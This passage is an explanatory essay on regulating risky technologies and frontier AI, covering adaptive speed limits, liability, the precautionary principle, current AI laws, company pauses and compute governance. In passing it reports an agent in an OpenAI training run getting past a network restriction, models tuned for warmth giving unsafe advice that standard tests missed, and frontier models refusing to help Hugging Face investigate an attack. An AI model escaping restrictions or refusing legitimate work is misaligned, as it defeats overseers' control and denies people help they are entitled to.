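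What people learn from longer use of a technology can depend on how widely it is used, and vice versa. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used the technology for a long time. A long trial on a few people and a short trial on many would both miss it, even if researchers combined the results. New evidence can also change what earlier results mean.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it made the decision itself, using only its own information, and sets that level as the cap for the period. The firm may choose any level up to the cap without paying a tax. As use and time bring new evidence, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it where it is.

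No other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. The proof has two parts.

1. The firm might know no more than the regulator. No rule can then do better than the regulator's own best plan, which is what the cap follows.
2. If the firm stays below the cap, it may have bad private information, or it may want to keep its scale low in case bad news arrives later. Either way, it minds the risk less than society does, so restraint that is worthwhile for the firm is worthwhile for society too.

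Suppose a further step would bring society 10 if the technology is good and cost it 20 if it is bad, while the firm would gain 10 but bear only 5 of the loss. Considering this step alone, society should take it if the chance of harm is below one third, but the firm would take it if the chance is below two thirds. If the firm holds back because the step looks too risky in itself, the chance of harm must be above two thirds, so holding back is right for society too. When the chance is between one third and two thirds, the firm will adopt as much as the cap allows unless it prefers to wait for more evidence, so society depends on the regulator to have set the cap well.

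An adaptive speed limit is also easy to keep to, because it already follows what the regulator would choose at each stage, so the regulator gains nothing by abandoning it. Under a complicated system of taxes, a firm might rush or delay in the hope that the regulator will change the taxes later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the technology can have only a finite number of levels, no other rule with the same worst-case guarantee leaves the regulator with nothing to gain by abandoning it. They also extend the model to cases where delay gives people time to build defences, which is another reason to limit speed.

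The proof assumes that the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society and knows at least as much as the regulator. A company afraid of lawsuits might hold back a useful technology, and a cap could not make it move faster. If firms could scale a technology back, the regulator could allow faster growth and correct mistakes later. The model also includes only one firm and assumes that the regulator can monitor and enforce the cap, so it leaves out rival companies and countries.

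The theory gives the form of the limit but not its level. To set the level, a regulator would still have to judge how likely the technology is to be harmful and how quickly the harm would show. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, thought the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The strength of that evidence depends on how long harm would take to appear. If the chance of serious harm was 10 percent in 2023 and such harm would take a year on average to appear, three years without it reduce the chance to 0.6 percent. If it would take twenty years on average, the chance is still 8.7 percent.

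## Regulating before the harm is seen

An adaptive speed limit needs a regulator allowed to act before anything has gone wrong. Some existing laws forbid a technology until its maker has shown it is safe, others let its use grow while officials watch for trouble, and under liability law, courts act only after a victim sues.

| Design | What triggers it | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
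| Proof of safety before use, through a licence or a moratorium | The wish to use the technology at all | New medicines, nuclear reactors | Knowing which harms to test for |
| Staged release, with monitoring and the power to stop | A warning sign | The World Health Organization's steps for testing modified mosquitoes | Harm that shows while use is still small |
| Liability | An injury | Lawsuits over faulty products | A surviving victim, a known cause and a defendant who can pay |

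A licensing office would probably have approved CFC-12 in 1930, since Midgley's tests were sound and nobody would have asked about its effect on the stratosphere. Monitoring can catch a harm that nobody thought to test for. The ozone readings at Halley did so, but only after the gas had spread throughout the atmosphere.

### Why liability fails for the largest harms

Courts act after the harm, but the prospect of paying damages can make a company careful beforehand. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, and no official would need to know which precautions those were. Governments endorsed liability in Principle 13 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which called on states to develop law on compensation for environmental damage.

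This reasoning assumes that the company can pay. Suppose a company with assets of $10 billion is about to release a product that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It would refuse a $20 million precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the precaution would spare society 500 times that amount in expected harm. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Higher damages would not change its decision, because it already stands to lose everything it owns.

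Compulsory insurance puts more money at stake and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the company. But insurers have limited assets too. Private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents, and companies would not build reactors without cover, so in 1957 the US Congress capped reactor owners' liability. The cap made the industry possible but left the public with the risk of losses above the cap.

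Latency and rarity also make it harder to win damages in court. A claimant usually has to show who caused the injury, and no cancer patient could show that worldwide fallout caused theirs. Many laws also set a deadline for suing. When five New Jersey dial painters sued their former employer in 1927, the company argued that the state's two-year limit had passed, though radium poisoning took longer than that to appear. The women settled the following year. If a product killed everyone, there would be no claimants or courts, so the company would pay no damages.

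According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear whether existing liability law is suitable for AI. Governments requested the report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, at a summit in 2023. Harm from an AI system is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and several parties may share responsibility: the developer of the model, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that used the application and the person who gave it instructions. Some experts still expect liability to give victims basic protection. It may also help prevent larger harms, if lawsuits over small ones make developers correct faults that could cause both.

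However, the fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from writing down what they know. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. They propose requiring developers to document their risks and letting courts compare one developer's records with another's, which would make a company look worse for having no records than for having worrying ones.

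### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is the main argument for acting before anyone has been harmed. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions of it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents by the time of Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), according to that paper. The versions differ so much that people who argue about the principle often have different rules in mind.

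The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government may still decline to act because the threat is not serious or the measure costs too much, and the principle does not specify how much evidence is enough. The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted before anyone had established the cause of the ozone hole, would easily satisfy Principle 15.

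Two other versions are much stricter. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature states that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". In 1998 a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, called for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. Its statement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. It also omits the Rio text's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective.

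### Trial without error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that strong precaution would make people less safe. In his view, safety comes mostly from experience. People try something and correct the errors they find, which makes them richer and better at coping with the next surprise. A rule that forbids any step whose outcome is unknown allows only "trial without error". It prevents some new harms but prolongs old ones that the new technology would have reduced. CFCs, for example, replaced refrigerants that were killing people in their homes. A regulator who had waited for full understanding would have protected the ozone layer but left the poisonous gases in kitchens for another forty years or more.

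Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, concludes that *resilience*, learning from errors how to recover in better shape, is usually a better strategy than prevention. But he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had described such a case in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

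This exception is nearly the same as the definition of a one-time catastrophe, so Wildavsky's work supports opponents of AI regulation less than it first appears to. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, the Washington think tank AEI (2024) used his work to argue against the bill, objecting that it relied on a government committee to choose the right safety measures. The criticism is fair, because a committee knows no more than anyone else about a technology nobody has used. Whether it also defeats the case for the bill depends on whether advanced AI could do harm that we could not recover from, and Wildavsky's theory of learning cannot settle that.

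### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a different objection, that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. For example, the World Charter's wording would forbid injecting particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, because nobody fully understands how the monsoon would respond. It would forbid further carbon emissions for the same reason. It would also forbid countries both to clean up the sulphur pollution that masks some warming and to leave it in the air, where it harms people's lungs.

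Sunstein argues that many people find the principle useful, even if it forbids everything, because they see only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, assume that nature is safer than technology, and worry about whichever disasters come easily to mind. They may react to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how unlikely it is, or overlook the side effects of a regulation. He adds that interested parties exploit these tendencies, such as European farmers who appeal to precaution to keep out American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

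In reply, the legal scholar Sachs defends the strong precautionary principle as a rule that the people who create a risk must research and justify it before anyone is harmed. On his reading it does not demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs, and he points out that American law already imposes this burden in places. This answers the charge of paralysis for most products, since a drug company can run the trials and then sell the drug. It helps less where nobody can produce the evidence. No one can prove that mirror bacteria are safe without making them, or that one millisievert is harmless without billions of mice. In such cases whoever bears the burden of proof will lose, so assigning the burden effectively decides the outcome.

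Sunstein (2006) later defended a narrower rule of his own in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which argues for precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic.

- People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a true catastrophe is. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.
- Politicians have a motive to delay without good reason, because the costs of a precaution arrive at once and the benefits may come long after they have left office.
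- *Risk*, where people know the probabilities, differs from *uncertainty*, where they do not. An average over possible outcomes means little if nobody can say how likely they are.

This principle gives more guidance than the strong version because few activities could plausibly cause a catastrophe. The original difficulty partly remains, though, because a technology that might cause a catastrophe may also help to prevent one, and a regulator then has to compare two worst cases.

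### Rules that expect to change

A regulator can also act early on weak evidence and plan to revise the rule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this as the default for any new technology. It draws on the American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who has long argued that regulation is itself a kind of technology, with benefits and side effects that people discover only through use. Regulators should therefore review each rule on a schedule to see what it did.

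Planned revision works well when information is scarce at first and the technology keeps changing. But it needs feedback, and a one-time catastrophe gives none until it is too late. The paper instead recommends specifying extreme outcomes in advance and writing scenarios for them, so that officials have at least imagined the disaster before it happens. The paper also warns that people react to rules by evading them or organising against them. In 1997, New Zealand farmers smuggled in a rabbit virus that their government had refused to import. If a ban is likely to fail in this way, the government also needs a plan for living with the technology.

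### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the same problem in AI an *evidence dilemma*. AI abilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

Regulation is delayed partly because standard tests can miss harms. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a regulator who licensed models on those scores would have judged the two versions equally safe. Companies also hold much of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private.

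The rest of the delay comes from lawmaking, which takes years. Some rules apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of computing to train. Developers have since found that a model can also improve by computing for longer each time it answers a question, which a training threshold does not capture. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that public bodies act on the best evidence available, state what they do not know, monitor the results and revise their controls. This is sensible for a hospital choosing software, but after an irreversible harm there may be no chance to revise the controls.

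Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should require before it acts. In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before they justify "highly committal" policy. They called for research on *marginal risk*, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools, and for a plan that matches possible policies to different future conditions. California's governor similarly argued that regulation should rest on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

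Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. Engineers took comfort from that record, although nine successes rule out only a failure rate above 28 percent. Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and complain that five of the seventeen authors they are answering had not disclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it.

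Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while *process* regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Uncertainty about the danger can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a reporting rule, because reporting reduces the uncertainty and little is lost if the danger turns out not to exist. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and five in part, while the United States had only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

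In practice the two sides are not far apart. Casper and Bommasani both helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Bommasani's group also wanted model registration, testing and incident reporting, though it did not say what part regulators should play. Acting on the reports is the harder problem. A company could fully document a growing danger and go on creating it, unless somebody has the power and the will to stop it.

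### Current AI rules by design

Few current rules give anyone that power. The table sorts the main ones for frontier models by when they act.

| Rule | Main requirements | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents; since August 2026 the European Commission can fine them, demand changes or restrict or recall a model | Before harm, if the Commission uses its powers in time |
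| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | Disclosure before harm; incident reports afterwards |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Similar duties, with registration and incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure before harm; incident reports afterwards |
| Illinois's audit law | Audits | Before harm, if somebody acts on the findings |
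| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Before harm, if the company keeps its promise |

None of these rules requires a developer to prove that a general model is safe before releasing it, as a drug company must for a medicine. The European rules come closest to staged release with a power to stop it. The Commission can order a recall before anyone is injured, but only of what the developer still controls, which excludes published weights. It must also learn of the danger in time, and for that it relies mostly on the developer's own reports. The European Union has postponed its separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

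The California and New York laws are process regulation in Casper's sense. They make it harder for a company to hide a danger or quietly abandon its own safety plan, but they do not set a level of risk at which it must stop. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord is self-policing and no court can enforce it.

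### Promises and pauses

AI companies have also set rules for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of these rest on *if-then commitments*, in which the company promises to add a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Several developers released models that year with extra protection because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. The precautionary principle calls for this kind of action, taken before a danger is confirmed.

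The later randomised trial with beginners was too small to show whether that protection had been necessary. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work, as when frontier models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack.

Promises to stop have proved weaker than promises to add safeguards. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate protections, but it dropped this pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But competition then weakens the commitment most when rivals are close together, which is also when every company is under the most pressure to hurry.

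Most of the pauses in 2026 followed incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

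One step came closer to precaution because it responded to what a model might be able to do. On 7 August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. The announcement still came less than a month after the Hugging Face attack, which had made the danger much easier to believe in.

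These decisions show that a developer can stop quickly and at real cost to itself, but the company that would lose money from each pause also decided how long it lasted. Waiting for an incident before acting can work as long as the incidents are small enough to survive.

### Whether governments can afford to wait

Governments may lose the ability to stop dangerous AI development before they decide they want to. Barnett (2026) makes this argument in *The Closing Window*, written for MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. He starts from a plan in which countries would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and inspect one another.

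The plan relies on frontier models needing far more hardware to train than to run. Training may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while the finished model runs on a few. A dangerous model's weights would fit into about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's disk, and a developer that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival country that it had done so. Barnett concludes that governments would have to act before anyone trains such a model.

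He describes fifteen ways they could lose the option. He rates four as reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and the refusal of states to allow inspections. He rates six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to many owners, and five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model and the discovery of more efficient training methods.

Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and that inspectors cannot find groups of fewer than 100. If the training time stays the same, the requirement would have to fall by a factor of about 1,000 before the training could escape detection. That would take a little over six years at the slower rate and about twenty months at the faster rate, a range so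 wide that governments could hardly plan around it.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. This argument is too convenient on its own, because an unknown deadline would justify acting at any date. His case is better where trends can be measured, such as the growth in the number of chips outside large data centres.

He also distinguishes between restraining AI now and keeping the ability to do so later, whose value is a form of Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. Suppose tracking chips costs 5 and would let governments avert a loss of 1,000 if AI turned out to need stopping. Tracking is worthwhile if the chance of needing it and using it successfully is above 0.5 percent. If an immediate halt would prevent the same loss but cost 200 in forgone benefits, the chance that it is needed and works would have to be above 20 percent.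 Someone who thinks the danger fairly unlikely could therefore reject a halt and still want the chips tracked.

Barnett describes the drawbacks of his measures as relatively small but does not estimate them, and some could be large. He wants new chips to work only if they can securely report their location. Anyone who controlled or broke into that mechanism might be able to switch off a hospital's computers or a political opponent's. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing from large cloud companies. This would make monitoring easier but give a few companies more power over who can use AI. Export controls on chip-making equipment could push the excluded countries to build their own chip industries and end the concentration of supply that the plan depends on.

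A mistaken early measure can also be hard to undo. Agencies and companies that benefit from a monitoring system will defend it even if AI turns out to be manageable, and restrictions on research may have deprived patients of treatments. However, if AI proves safe, a government can repeal a duty to report dangerous abilities and will have lost little besides the time spent on paperwork. Mistaken restrictions on research and chip ownership would do more damage, so they need better evidence than a reporting rule does.
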